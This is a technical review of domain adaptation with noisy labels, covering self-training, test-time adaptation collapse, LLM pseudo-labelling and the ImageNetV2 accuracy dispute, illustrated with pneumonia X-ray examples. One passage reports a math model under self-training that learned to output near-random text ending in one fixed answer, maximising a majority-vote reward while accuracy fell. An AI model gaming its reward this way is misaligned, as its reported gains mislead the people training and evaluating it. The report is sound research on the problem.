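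Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation*, adapt models that classify graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. They object that the theorem assumes that every class shifts by the same amount. Shifts in graph data tend to differ between classes and also to change the links. They add that near-certain error requires a large shift along the line between the classes, and that the theorem covers training on the whole target domain, while most practical methods train on selected examples.

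Their answer is a guarantee for a selected part of the target domain, which they call the safe subspace. It contains the examples for which the source model's confidence is at least $\tau$ and enough of the nearest neighbours have the same label with similar confidence. On those examples the noise rate is at most

$$1-\tau+\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the most by which the model's confidence there overstates the true probability of its label. If $\tau-\beta$ is above one half, every selected label is more likely right than wrong, and ordinary methods for noisy labels apply again.

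How much this helps depends on $\beta$. At the hospital where scores are 1 higher, a source model trained on clean labels is 90% confident of pneumonia at a score of 1.1, where the true probability is 55%. Selecting only examples with at least 90% confidence gives $\beta = 0.35$ and a noise rate of at most 45%. Lowering the cut-off to 80% gives $\beta = 0.45$ and a bound of 65%, which allows most of the pseudo-labels to be wrong. To keep the bound below 50%, the cut-off has to exceed 88% for a shift of 1, and 99% for a shift of 2.3. Without target labels, nobody knows which cut-off applies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no source-free method can certify pseudo-labels without some assumption of this kind. They also check for agreement among neighbours to guard against isolated, overconfident predictions, but this doesn't lower the bound.

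### When self-training corrects itself and when it drifts

Training a model on its own hard labels, which give each example a definite class instead of a probability, can leave its predictions unchanged. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove this for linear classifiers in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. The model's predictions already match every label, so scaling up the weights can make the loss as small as possible without changing any prediction. In the X-ray example, labels assigned with a threshold of 0.805 divide the data exactly at 0.805, so a new model fitted to them learns the same threshold and misses the same 79% of pneumonia cases.

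Any improvement must therefore come from something other than the labels, such as an assumption about how the data cluster. Regularisation, which limits the size of the weights, is one way to introduce such an assumption, because it favours a boundary far from the examples on both sides. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, removing regularisation lowered accuracy after self-training from 84% to 77% on portrait photographs and from 88% to 46% on rotated digits. More unlabelled data didn't close the gap.

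A simple rule of this kind resets the threshold to the midpoint between the average scores of the two pseudo-labelled groups. The table shows three rounds of this rule at two hospitals. One is the hospital from before, where scores are 1 lower, half the patients have pneumonia and the starting threshold was learned from noisy source labels. At the other, scores haven't shifted and the source labels were clean, but 95% of the patients are healthy.

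| Round | Half healthy, scores 1 lower: threshold | Error | 95% healthy, no change in scores: threshold | Healthy patients wrongly flagged | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.81 | 39.6% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 26.9% | −0.29 | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| 2 | −0.40 | 20.0% | −0.48 | 30.2% | 29.0% |
| 3 | −0.66 | 17.3% | −0.60 | 34.5% | 33.1% |

At the hospital with equal numbers, self-training nearly repairs the combined damage from noise and shift. The threshold approaches −1, the best value for that hospital, even though 79% of the pneumonia cases started with the wrong label. The rule can recover because it uses the two groups' average scores as well as their labels. The few X-rays above the threshold have high scores, which raises the midpoint, but the much larger group below has a low average, which lowers it more.

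At the mostly healthy hospital, the same rule more than doubles the error. Of every 1,000 X-rays, the starting threshold labels about 193 as pneumonia, and 151 of these come from healthy patients with high scores. Their scores lower the average of the "pneumonia" group, so the midpoint falls and the next round labels more healthy patients as having pneumonia. The best threshold for this population is about +1.47, so every round moves the threshold in the wrong direction. It settles near −0.83, where the model flags 43% of healthy patients.

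Self-training can also undo a benefit of label noise. Labels from annotators who miss pneumonia produce a threshold of 0.805, which suits a mostly healthy population better than the threshold from clean labels and gives an error of 5.5%. One round of self-training moves the threshold to 0.18 and raises the error to 12.3%.

More sophisticated self-training has a similar weakness. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyses a linear classifier that repeatedly trains on its own labels for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The result is close to training on correct labels when the classes are about equally common, but much worse when they are very unequal, though still better than training only on the original labelled data. The imbalance distorts the classifier's bias term, which sets its threshold, relative to its weights. Fixing the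 bias term at its original value and gradually moving from soft labels (probabilities) to hard ones nearly closed the gap with training on correct labels. The analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but Takahashi checked its predictions against simulations.

Theory for neural networks also relies on the structure of the data. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) assumes "expansion", which roughly means that the examples of a class are connected rather than split into isolated groups. If training also makes the network give the same answer for slightly altered versions of an input, the new model can become more accurate than the one that produced its pseudo-labels. A shift that merges two classes would weaken this argument, because examples with different correct labels would then be connected.

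Self-training works better across a series of small shifts than across one large shift. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to classify the gender of American high school students in portraits from 1905 to 1935. It scored 98% on new portraits from those years but 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised the 75% to only 77%. Self-training on unlabelled portraits from the years between, one period at a time, raised it to 84%, because each step was small enough for most of the pseudo-labels to be right.

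The errors can still multiply along the way. Kumar and colleagues construct a worst case in which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A model that starts with a loss of 1% could get there in 14 steps. If wrong source labels doubled the starting loss, it would get there two steps sooner. This case isn't typical, but it shows how a slow drift can do more harm than any single step.

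### Errors that build up during test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, the model often keeps updating indefinitely on incoming data. Many methods use entropy minimisation, which trains the model to be more confident in its current predictions. This reinforces those predictions much as pseudo-labelling does, but without explicit pseudo-labels.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) tested this on images of breast tissue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a network on images from one hospital to tell tumours from normal tissue, then adapted it to unlabelled images from two other hospitals, where about half the images show tumours.

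| Target hospital | Truly normal | Predicted normal before adaptation | Predicted normal after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At hospital 4 the adaptation removed most of the skew. At hospital 5 the model ended up classifying every image as normal, a failure known as model collapse. The proportions imply that before adaptation the model missed at least 26% of the tumours at hospital 4 and at least 70% at hospital 5, so the collapse happened where most tumours already had the wrong label. Nielen and colleagues explain that the shift had moved many tumour images among the normal ones, and entropy minimisation tightened the merged group instead of separating it.

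One half isn't a universal limit, though, because a wrong class can take over without starting with a majority if it attracts far more images than any other class. With 1,000 classes of photographs and heavy artificial fog, the model initially labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser", when only 0.2% were. After adaptation, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser".

A change in class frequencies can harm a model even if it never trains on pseudo-labels. Batch normalisation layers, found in many networks, rescale internal signals using their average and spread, and a common adaptation step recomputes these statistics from the current batch of target images. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that this works when only the inputs have shifted, but that the model starts mistaking common classes for rare ones when class frequencies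 change too. In the mostly healthy X-ray example, the average score is −0.9. Subtracting it would centre healthy patients on −0.1, and a threshold of 0 would then flag 46% of them. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images where the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, Jang and Chung found that recomputing the statistics gave worse results than no adaptation. Any pseudo-labels generated afterwards will contain these mistakes.

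To limit the build-up of errors, many methods train a "student" copy of the model on labels from a "teacher" copy, whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that this only delays the problem. They adapted a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to a stream of corrupted ones, in which blur, noise and similar faults followed one another, and repeated the stream 20 times. They also tested a teacher that never changes, and CCC, a separate long stream with no repetition. The table gives average accuracy when the loss trains the student to match the teacher's predictions.

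| Teacher | One pass | 20 passes | CCC stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Moving average of the student | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen source model | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

Adapting with an averaged teacher appears to work over a single pass, but over 20 passes it leaves the model far worse off than without adaptation. The usual setting keeps 99.9% of the teacher at each step and adds 0.1% of the student. After 5,000 steps, the original parameters make up less than 1% of the average, and the rest comes from students trained on earlier mistakes. This makes the teacher's labels worse, which makes the next student worse too. A frozen teacher still makes the source model's errors, including any it learned from wrong source labels, but its errors can't grow.

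Sójka and colleagues ran 40 long tests, covering four published methods, five datasets and two batch sizes. The versions with an averaged teacher were less accurate than the unadapted model in 21 tests, and those with a frozen teacher in three. The researchers also measured the share of examples that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. This share usually grew over the stream with averaged teachers and stayed level with frozen ones.

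A frozen teacher isn't always better. With the CoTTA method on the repeated ImageNet stream, the averaged teacher reached 52.8% and the frozen one 35.4%, because the frozen teacher held the student too close to the source model. But multiplying the learning rate by ten cut the averaged version to 4.1%. It's also unclear how much the frozen teacher's labels contributed to its scores in the table, because recomputing the batch normalisation statistics alone gave almost the same scores (31.4% on the repeated stream and 27.3% on CCC) in a separate comparison with batches of 64 images. A frozen teacher did better with a different loss, which trains the network's features instead of its predictions (36.9% and 31.8%).

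Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how far the outcome depends on the difficulty of the shift, using easy, medium and hard versions of CCC. ETA, which minimises entropy on selected examples, raised accuracy from the unadapted model's 33.9% to 43.2% on the easy version and from 16.9% to 19.0% on the medium one. On the hard version, it lowered accuracy from 1.27% to 0.32%. It predicted a variety of classes at first, then abruptly stopped predicting any of the ten classes the researchers tracked.

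Restoring the source model's parameters every 1,000 steps raised ETA's accuracy on the hard version to 9.8%. Lim and colleagues' method reached 17.1%. It resets only when predictions become unusually concentrated in a few classes, and it starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels appears first. Resetting erases what the model learned from its own mistakes, but it can't remove the source model's errors.

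Short tests can miss these failures. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) adapted a model over 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images without resetting it, and found no collapse with any of three methods. One of them, TENT, was 74.4% accurate the first time it processed images with random noise and 76.4% accurate the second time. In Sójka and colleagues' tests on a longer, repeated stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, TENT averaged 20.1% accuracy, against 56.5% without adaptation. The two results are consistent if errors need time to build up, but a developer who relied on the shorter test would have no warning of the later drop in accuracy.

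The problem also affects text models. *CTTA-T* (2025), which adapts them through sequences of tasks, reports that every existing method it compared collapsed on long sequences of hard tasks, while its own stayed stable or declined only slightly.

### Labels written by large models

Large language models can label data in almost any target domain, which makes them an attractive substitute for annotators. Their mistakes can also build up when a model learns from its own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the pseudo-label, and training rewarded the solutions that agreed with it. For comparison, they also trained the model with rewards based on the correct answers.

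The researchers trained on three sets of problems and tested on three competitions outside the training sets. At its best, self-training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with every training set, and with two of them it matched training on correct answers. With the third, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training on correct answers, and then fell. Accuracy from training on correct answers kept improving slowly.

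The model's reward rose sharply as its accuracy fell. It had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. All 32 solutions then agreed, so the reward was as high as possible. Training for more than two passes through one of the other training sets led to a similar collapse. Stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers, preserves the gain. Pseudo-labels from a fixed earlier version of the model also kept training stable, for the same reason that a frozen teacher did with images.

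Voting changes the kind of noise in the labels, making them better where the model's most common answer is right and worse where it isn't. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A single solution is wrong 70% of the time, but a vote among 32 picks that wrong answer about 80% of the time, and a vote among thousands would nearly always pick it. If the two percentages were reversed, the vote among 32 would pick the right answer about 80% of the time. Where voting makes labels worse, the noise is close to the unbounded noise in the theorem.

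The same dividing line appears when a small model learns from a large one that was itself trained on inaccurate labels. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives the conditions under which each model predicts correctly. For the large model, the correct class must be more common among the labels than every wrong class by a certain margin. A small model trained on the large model's single best answer needs the same margin, so the extra step doesn't help. If the large model gives its two best answers instead, the correct class only has to be the most common one, by any margin. These results are for an idealised model of training, and they don't show how often real labels meet the conditions.

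Large models also differ in the mistakes they make. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained small models to find names of people, places and similar items in English text, using four datasets, each with three sets of machine-written labels. It found no single pattern of errors across the label sets. Adjusting the training to the errors worked best when the adjustment matched the particular labeller, but finding out which errors a labeller makes requires a small set of clean labels from the domain in question.

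## Why a fall in accuracy does not reveal its cause

A hospital that adopts a pneumonia model from elsewhere can have its own specialists label a few hundred X-rays and count the model's mistakes. Suppose the model gets 22.9% wrong, when the hospital had expected 15.9%, the best possible error in the two-class example. Wrong labels in the source data, a different scanner, or a different mix of patients could each produce that result.

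### Three worlds with the same result

In World A, the source annotators recorded 40% of pneumonia cases as healthy, which raised the model's threshold from 0 to 0.805. The two hospitals are otherwise identical.

In World B, the source labels are correct and the threshold is 0, but the target hospital's scanner lowers every score by 0.805.

In World C, the source labels are correct and the scanners match, but the source hospital treats many former miners whose old lung scars look exactly like pneumonia. Among source patients with such a shadow, 60% have pneumonia and 40% have only scars. The hospital correctly labels the scarred patients "healthy", meaning free of pneumonia. The target hospital has no miners, so everyone there with such a shadow has pneumonia. The model learns a threshold of 0.805, the best one for the source hospital.

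| | World A: wrong source labels | World B: different scanner | World C: different patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's threshold | 0.805 | 0 | 0.805 |
| Target pneumonia cases missed | 42.3% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Healthy target patients flagged | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Target error | 22.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Average score, source / target | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.805 | 0 / 0 |
| Error on new source X-rays, scored against source labels | 26.0% | 15.9% | 26.0% |

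Worlds A and B produce the same mistakes because raising the threshold by 0.805 has the same effect as lowering every score by 0.805. Sorting the mistakes into missed cases and false alarms doesn't tell the worlds apart, since both rates are the same in A and B.

Unlabelled X-rays can distinguish these two worlds. The average of 100 target scores has a standard error of about 0.14, so a drop of 0.805 would be hard to miss. Wrong labels can't affect this comparison because it doesn't use labels. The model's error on new source X-rays also differs, at 26.0% in World A and 15.9% in World B. But both comparisons need information from the source hospital. In source-free adaptation, the target hospital may have only the model, although any batch normalisation layers in it store averages from the source data.

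A difference in inputs doesn't prove that the inputs caused the fall in accuracy. If the target X-rays in World A were also slightly brighter, without changing the model's scores, a comparison of images would detect the difference even though wrong labels caused all of the extra error.

Unlabelled inputs don't determine the size of the loss either. Suppose the target scores are distributed exactly as in World B, but the scanner is unchanged and the new hospital sees different patients. If each score carries the same chance of pneumonia as before, the model's error is 14.8%, compared with 22.9% in World B. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that if the source data and target inputs are compatible with two different rules for labelling the target inputs, some classifier has a different target error under each rule.

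### Why no test separates wrong labels from a changed rule

Worlds A and C can't be separated even with unlimited data. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer has source inputs with one recorded label each, and target inputs, possibly with correct labels.
2. Worlds A and C give the same probability to every dataset of this kind.
3. Whatever the developer calculates depends only on the dataset.
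4. Any test for wrong labels therefore gives a positive result equally often in both worlds. A test that detects the errors in 95% of cases in World A raises a false alarm in 95% of cases in World C.

Only the second step needs checking. Let $\eta(x)$ be the share of patients with score $x$ who belong to the group with shadows. In World A, all patients in this group have pneumonia and the annotators record 60% of them correctly, so the label "pneumonia" appears with probability $0.6\,\eta(x)$. In World C, only 60% of the group have pneumonia and the annotators record all of those cases, so the probability is again $0.6\,\eta(x)$. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and at the target hospital a patient with score $x$ has pneumonia with probability $\eta(x)$ in both.

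Infinitely many combinations of the two causes give the same result. For example, the annotators might miss 20% of pneumonia cases while 25% of the shadows are scars, which gives $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$.

*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves a version of this result for unlabelled images. If only the labelling rule changes and the distribution of images stays the same, every statistic computed from the images also keeps the same distribution. Target labels help to detect that the recorded rules differ, but they don't show whether the source labels were wrong. DISDE, a method that splits a change in performance into parts due to the inputs and to the labelling rule, would attribute the change to the rule in both World A and World C.

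The distinction hardly matters for the target hospital, since a threshold of 0 is best in both worlds, but it matters a great deal at the source hospital. Lowering the threshold to 0 there cuts the true error from 22.9% to 15.9% in World A but raises it from 26.0% to 29.5% in World C, where the model starts to diagnose pneumonia in miners with scars.

Whether the worlds can be told apart also depends on what the hospitals record. If the files include occupation, World C is easy to recognise. In World C, every clear shadow among source patients who never worked in a mine would be labelled "pneumonia", whereas in World A 40% of those shadows would still be labelled "healthy".

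Random labelling errors cause a milder problem when both domains have labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tests an estimator of concept shift on artificial data in which the same input has a numerical label exactly 1.0 higher in the target domain. The estimate stayed close to 1.0 when the random label error had a standard deviation of up to 0.5. As the error grew far beyond 1.0, the shift became harder to identify.

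### What counts as the correct label

Worlds A and C differ only if each X-ray has a correct label. A laboratory test can settle whether a patient has pneumonia, but many labels have no such check. If there is a single right size cut-off for suspicious lung nodules, at least one of the two hospitals with different cut-offs has been mislabelling nodules. If the cut-off is a matter of local policy, both sets of labels are correct and the difference is concept shift.

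Li and colleagues face the same difficulty with label shift, since wrong labels can also change the recorded class frequencies. They distinguish label noise from label shift by what the developer wants to preserve. Methods for label shift mainly fit the model to the target distribution, while methods for noisy labels mainly try to keep the characteristics of the source. The same data could therefore count as noisy for one purpose and shifted for another.

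Careful relabelling doesn't always settle whether a label is wrong. Two groups have independently rechecked the labels of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to one set of new labels and 15.7% according to the other. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

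In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as a measurement that may contain error, as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. They divide the error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing influences such as fatigue. For example, two people may both misjudge the claim that a study proves coffee cures depression, because the claim is confusing. Someone without medical knowledge may misjudge a claim about vitamin D every time, and a tired person may get an easy question about Venus wrong once.

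Repeated labels help to separate these sources. Having the same person label an item twice reveals passing influences, and having several people label it reveals stable differences between them. Chew and colleagues also describe a second version of the model, for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, in which each annotator may have a different true label. They offer a diagnostic for choosing between the two versions, and found evidence of each kind of error in a dataset where several people judged how pairs of sentences relate.

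The diagnostic depends on annotators disagreeing. If all the annotators at the source hospital follow the same mistaken handbook, they will give the same wrong labels, and those labels will look just like correct ones. Someone from outside would have to recheck the cases to find the errors. In World C even a recheck could mislead, because an outside radiologist who sees only the X-rays would mistake the miners' scars for pneumonia and conclude that the source labels were wrong.

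### Assumptions that restore an answer

The data alone fit several explanations, so any method that separates label noise from a changed labeling rule needs extra labels or an extra assumption.

The problem exists even within one domain. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example with three classes, where the recorded labels for one input have probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. Two transition matrices fit these probabilities equally well, but one gives clean probabilities of about 18%, 59% and 23%, and the other gives 13%, 70% and 17%. Under both matrices, each class is more likely to receive its correct label than any other label.

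They show that the answer becomes unique, apart from the names of the classes, if each example has at least $2C-1$ independent noisy labels, where $C$ is the number of classes. That is three labels per example for two classes and 1,999 for 1,000 classes.

Collecting three labels per X-ray would distinguish World A from World C. In World A, three annotators who each miss 40% of pneumonia cases independently would all agree on an X-ray with an unmistakable shadow only 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$). In World C, they record correct diagnoses, so they would always agree. This test works only if the annotators' mistakes are independent, which they would not be if the annotators shared a handbook.

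Nguyen and colleagues avoid extra annotation by generating the additional labels from similar training examples. Their method did well on several noisy-label benchmarks, but it couldn't separate Worlds A and C because it generates the labels from recorded data that are identical in the two worlds.

A more common assumption is that the noise is class-conditional and that some examples, called anchor points, certainly belong to a class. If the clearest shadows always mean pneumonia and only 60% of them are labeled "pneumonia", the annotators must miss 40% of pneumonia cases. This estimate is correct in World A. In World C every label is correct, but the calculation still gives 40%, and a developer who "corrected" the labels would give the source hospital a worse model. The assumption can also be partly false. If 90% of the clearest shadows are pneumonia and annotators miss a third of those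 cases, the calculation still gives 40%, not the true one third.

Instance-dependent noise requires stronger assumptions. In *MIND*, Ren (2026) calls estimating a separate transition matrix for every input ill-posed without further constraints. Ren therefore treats each matrix as a blend of a few basic ones, one for each typical pattern of error, such as confusion at the edges of objects. Ren's theorem assumes that each pattern has a region of the network's features where it alone applies, and that the correct label dominates within each basic matrix.

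These conditions aren't enough as stated. Worlds A and C both satisfy them with a single error pattern, since the correct label is always the most likely one, yet they produce the same data from different matrices. In practice, the method avoids this ambiguity by using the model's own predictions in place of the correct labels, so its answer depends on how good those predictions are. The number of basic matrices also limits the method, because Ren's bound on the approximation error shrinks slowly as matrices are added. If the error patterns vary along ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many matrices.

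Other assumptions restrict the shift instead of the noise. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes sparse joint shift, in which the class frequencies and a few input features may change together. Given the class and the changed features, the distribution of the remaining features must stay the same. For example, the rate at which customers cancel a service might rise in some states and fall in others, while cancelling customers within each state have the same mix of other features as before.

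Under this assumption, unlabelled target data can determine the whole shift, provided the unchanged features have sufficiently different distributions for different combinations of class and changed features. Chen and colleagues show that this condition is necessary, and that it fails if more than half the features may change. On datasets with natural shifts, their method reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

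Chen and colleagues assume that the source labels are correct. If the inputs look the same in both domains, as in Worlds A and C, this assumption implies that nothing has changed. The predicted target error is then the 26.0% measured at the source, but the true error is 22.9%. The table shows what a developer would conclude from the data under each assumption.

| Assumption | Conclusion from the data | World A | World C |
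|---|---|---|---|
| The source labels are correct (with target labels for comparison) | The hospitals follow different rules | Wrong | Right |
| The hospitals follow the same rule (with target labels for comparison) | Annotators missed 40% of pneumonia | Right | Wrong |
| Noise is class-conditional and the clearest shadows are always pneumonia | Annotators missed 40% of pneumonia | Right | Wrong |
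| The source labels are correct and only class frequencies may change | Nothing changed, and the target error is 26.0% | Wrong | Wrong |

The estimates behind these conclusions would look equally precise whether the assumption were true or false. Collecting more data of the same kind would narrow their error bars without showing which is the case.

### When the test labels are wrong too

So far the target hospital has had correct test labels. If the test labels contain errors, the measured fall in accuracy may itself be wrong. Suppose that a two-class model has a true error of $e$, and that a random share $\rho$ of the test labels are flipped, regardless of whether the model is right. The model then appears wrong when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong:

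$$e_{\text{measured}} = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,e$$

Suppose a model has a true error of 10% in the source domain and 20% in the target domain. If 10% of the labels are flipped in one test set or both, the measured errors are as follows.

| Where the test labels are noisy | Source error | Target error | Apparent fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test set | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
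| Source only | 18% | 20% | 2 points |
| Target only | 10% | 26% | 16 points |
| Both | 18% | 26% | 8 points |

Errors in only the source test labels hide most of the loss. If 15% of those labels were flipped, the measured source error would be 22%, and the model would seem to improve when it moved to the target domain. Errors in only the target labels exaggerate the loss, and could make one appear even if the model performs equally well in both domains.

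With two classes, label noise at the same rate $\rho$ in both test sets multiplies the measured fall by $1-2\rho$. With many classes the fall shrinks less, because a wrong prediction rarely matches a wrong label by chance. With 1,000 classes and 10% noise in both sets, the 10-point fall would appear as about 9 points.

A developer who knows the noise rate can solve the formula for $e$, but the result is sensitive to that rate. A measured error of 18% corresponds to a true error of 10% if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 4.3% if 15% are wrong.

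The formula also assumes that the model doesn't share the annotators' mistakes, which is false for ImageNet. According to Guo, a standard network, ResNet-50, is marked wrong on about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those have a wrong label, or about 7% of all the images. Since 11.1% of all labels are wrong, the network must give the same wrong answer as the label on roughly 4% of the images, and it is marked correct on each one. If the label errors were spread randomly over the 1,000 classes, the network would almost never match them.

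Accuracy can fall without any distribution shift. A model that has learned a systematic mistake from its annotators scores well on test labels that contain the same mistake. When another hospital tests the model on identical patients with more careful labels, its measured error rises, and the hospital may blame the patients or the scanner.

### The ImageNetV2 dispute

Researchers have argued over a real fall in accuracy of this kind since 2019. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating the process that had produced ImageNet's validation set. The photographs came from the same website and a similar period, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the same labelling task. Models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new images, with the best one falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

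Recht and colleagues ruled out chance as the cause of the drop, because a test set of 10,000 images gives a margin of error of about one point. They also thought it unlikely that developers had tuned their models too closely to the old test set. If they had, the newest models would have improved least on the new images, but each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. They concluded that the models couldn't cope with slightly harder images.

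To keep the two sets equally difficult, they had chosen new images for each class with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who agree that it shows the proposed class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this step was flawed because it estimated each frequency from only about ten workers.

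Suppose one pile of coins is rigged to land heads every time and another pile is fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, those coins will have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, most candidate photographs matched their class less well than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a quality check. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to have been lucky with its ten workers. In a simple model with settings chosen for illustration, using ten workers per image makes the new test set equivalent to one in which about 29% of the images come straight from the unfiltered pool.

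Engstrom and colleagues tested this by showing images from both sets, each to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the original measurements, the new images had a slightly higher frequency, 73% against 71%. They estimated how much accuracy would have fallen if the true frequencies had matched.

| Correction | Remaining fall in accuracy |
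|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweight the new images using the 40-worker frequencies | 5.7 points |
| Also correct for remaining error with the jackknife, which re-estimates after leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The corrected figure of 3.6 points depends on the statistical model, although the other methods also cut the fall by at least half. The remaining gap could be even smaller, because the correction does not account for differences between workers, some of whom accept almost any image. It also does not account for the old images having passed two rounds of judgment by different workers, while the new ones passed only one.

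The correction also weakens part of the original argument. After it, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set goes with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so the figures are no longer strong evidence that the models weren't tuned to the old test set.

The correction doesn't make the models any better on ImageNetV2. Errors in the workers' judgments led to the selection of photographs that really were less clear, so in this case noise in the labelling process caused the distribution shift.

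Photographs often show several objects but have only one official label, which explains at most part of the fall. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, checked every prediction that 72 models made on about 40,000 images from the two test sets and accepted any correct answer. All the models still lost 5 to 8 percentage points on the new images. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the best model from 95.5% to 89.6%.

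Part of the apparent improvement comes from measuring the change in percentage points. Under the new scoring, ResNet-50's error rose from 15.8% to 24.3%, a factor of 1.54. Under the original scoring, the error of ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family, rose from 21.7% to 33.0%, a factor of 1.52. Accepting several labels lowered the error on both sets by a similar proportion, so the relative increase stayed about the same.

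Shankar and colleagues also had five trained people classify 1,000 images from each set. Each person's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the sets. Three of them had reviewed the images more than six months earlier, but the gaps were just as small for the two who had never seen the images.

The original team's reply rests on the human results. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which several members of that team co-wrote, argues that an ideal classifier should lose little accuracy between the two sets, because people lose little. Among the 204 models tested, a few trained on far more data did slightly better than expected, but the largest improvement reduced the fall only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The paper's goal is models that handle the new images as well as people do, even if selection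 frequency explains the fall.

That reply is reasonable as a goal for models, but it doesn't contradict the correction by Engstrom and colleagues. The 3.6 points are an estimate of how much accuracy models would lose on a properly matched test set, while the human scores show that a better classifier could avoid losing accuracy on the actual test set.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the fall in accuracy to images with several valid labels. They cite an estimate that such images make up 34.4% of ImageNetV2 and 30.0% of the original set. They gave 315 models as many guesses on each image as it has valid labels, and report that the accuracy gap between the two sets shrank substantially.

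The difference in the share of images with several labels can't explain much by itself. If accuracy on each type of image were the same in both sets, a 4.4-percentage-point difference in the mix could lower overall accuracy by at most 4.4 points, and only if models got every single-label image right and every other image wrong. Most of any effect would have to come from images with several labels being harder in ImageNetV2, for example because the official label more often names a minor object.

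Label errors in the test sets are harder to rule out now than they were in 2020. Taori and colleagues relied on test sets that people had carefully reviewed to include only correct labels. Guo examined the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong and found that 61% of those in the old set and 67% of those in ImageNetV2 were mislabeled. A model's failure on a mislabeled image is weak evidence that the image is hard.

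The same doubt applies to benchmarks that researchers build from images that models misclassify, such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. Low accuracy on them could come from wrong labels as well as from unusual images. Guo estimates that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers, but scoring the best model against corrected labels changed its accuracy by only about one point.

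## Measurements that can separate the causes

With more data, a developer can measure differences between the three worlds that produce the same 22.9% target error. In World A the source labels were wrong, in World B the scanner was different, and in World C the source hospital treated miners whose scars look like pneumonia. The table lists five measurements, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and their results in each world.

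| Measurement | World A: wrong source labels | World B: different scanner | World C: different patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average score, source to target | 0 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Wrong labels in the target test set | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong labels in a random source sample, by laboratory test | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Clearest shadows labelled "pneumonia", source / target | 60% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 100% |
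| Target error after retraining on the rechecked source labels | 15.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

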